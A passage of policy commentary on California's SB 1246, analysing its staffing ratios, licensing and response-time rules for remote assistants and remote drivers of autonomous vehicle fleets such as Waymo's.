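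*California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, objects that the ratio treated remote drivers and remote assistants alike and ignored how often vehicles request help. It also calls the California licence requirement arbitrary.

The arithmetic supports the foundation's position on ratios. A fleet of 3,000 cars would need 1,000 assistants on duty at one for every three cars, or 600 at one for every five, compared with the 70 that Waymo had in February. If each car sent one request an hour and each request took a minute, 600 assistants would be busy for about five minutes an hour. They could handle a surge to almost 12 requests per car per hour, which would have been valuable in the San Francisco blackout. But they would be mostly idle for the rest of the year, which can make people less alert. A company that reduced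 needless requests would also still need the same number of assistants under a fixed ratio.

A ratio makes more sense for remote driving, because a person can safely drive only one moving vehicle at a time. A latency limit also makes more sense for remote driving, and it would have to be lower at higher permitted speeds.

By July, lawmakers had replaced the ratio with a duty to have enough staff to respond "immediately" to all calls and incidents, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026). The official summary of the final law includes neither the ratio nor that duty for remote assistants. According to the summary, only remote drivers must still be located in the US and hold a licence valid in California. These requirements will change little at first, since Waymo does not use remote driving and Tesla's remote operators already work in Texas and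 California.

The committee also criticised a requirement, still in place at that point, that technicians work either for the manufacturer or for a contractor with at least 50 technicians. It called this minimum "seemingly arbitrary", because a small local towing firm might reach a stranded car sooner. It was equally doubtful about a broad duty to report fleet-wide emergencies, because this could overwhelm dispatchers with notices about minor incidents.

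Performance duties can also be badly written. The final law requires companies to have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. If that maximum means the number their staff can handle, a company with fewer assistants would need less capacity, however many cars were waiting. A fine that starts after 30 minutes also gives a company little incentive to act quickly when its car is blocking a fire engine.

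The better approach is for the law to set qualifications for remote drivers, who can directly cause a crash, and to judge remote assistance by its results. The law would then need to limit waiting times, including during surges in requests, and require the rate of wrong answers to be published. SB 1246 covers technicians' response times, but its official summary does not mention assistants' accuracy. Its quarterly reports will start no earlier than July 2028, six months after Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles on the road.
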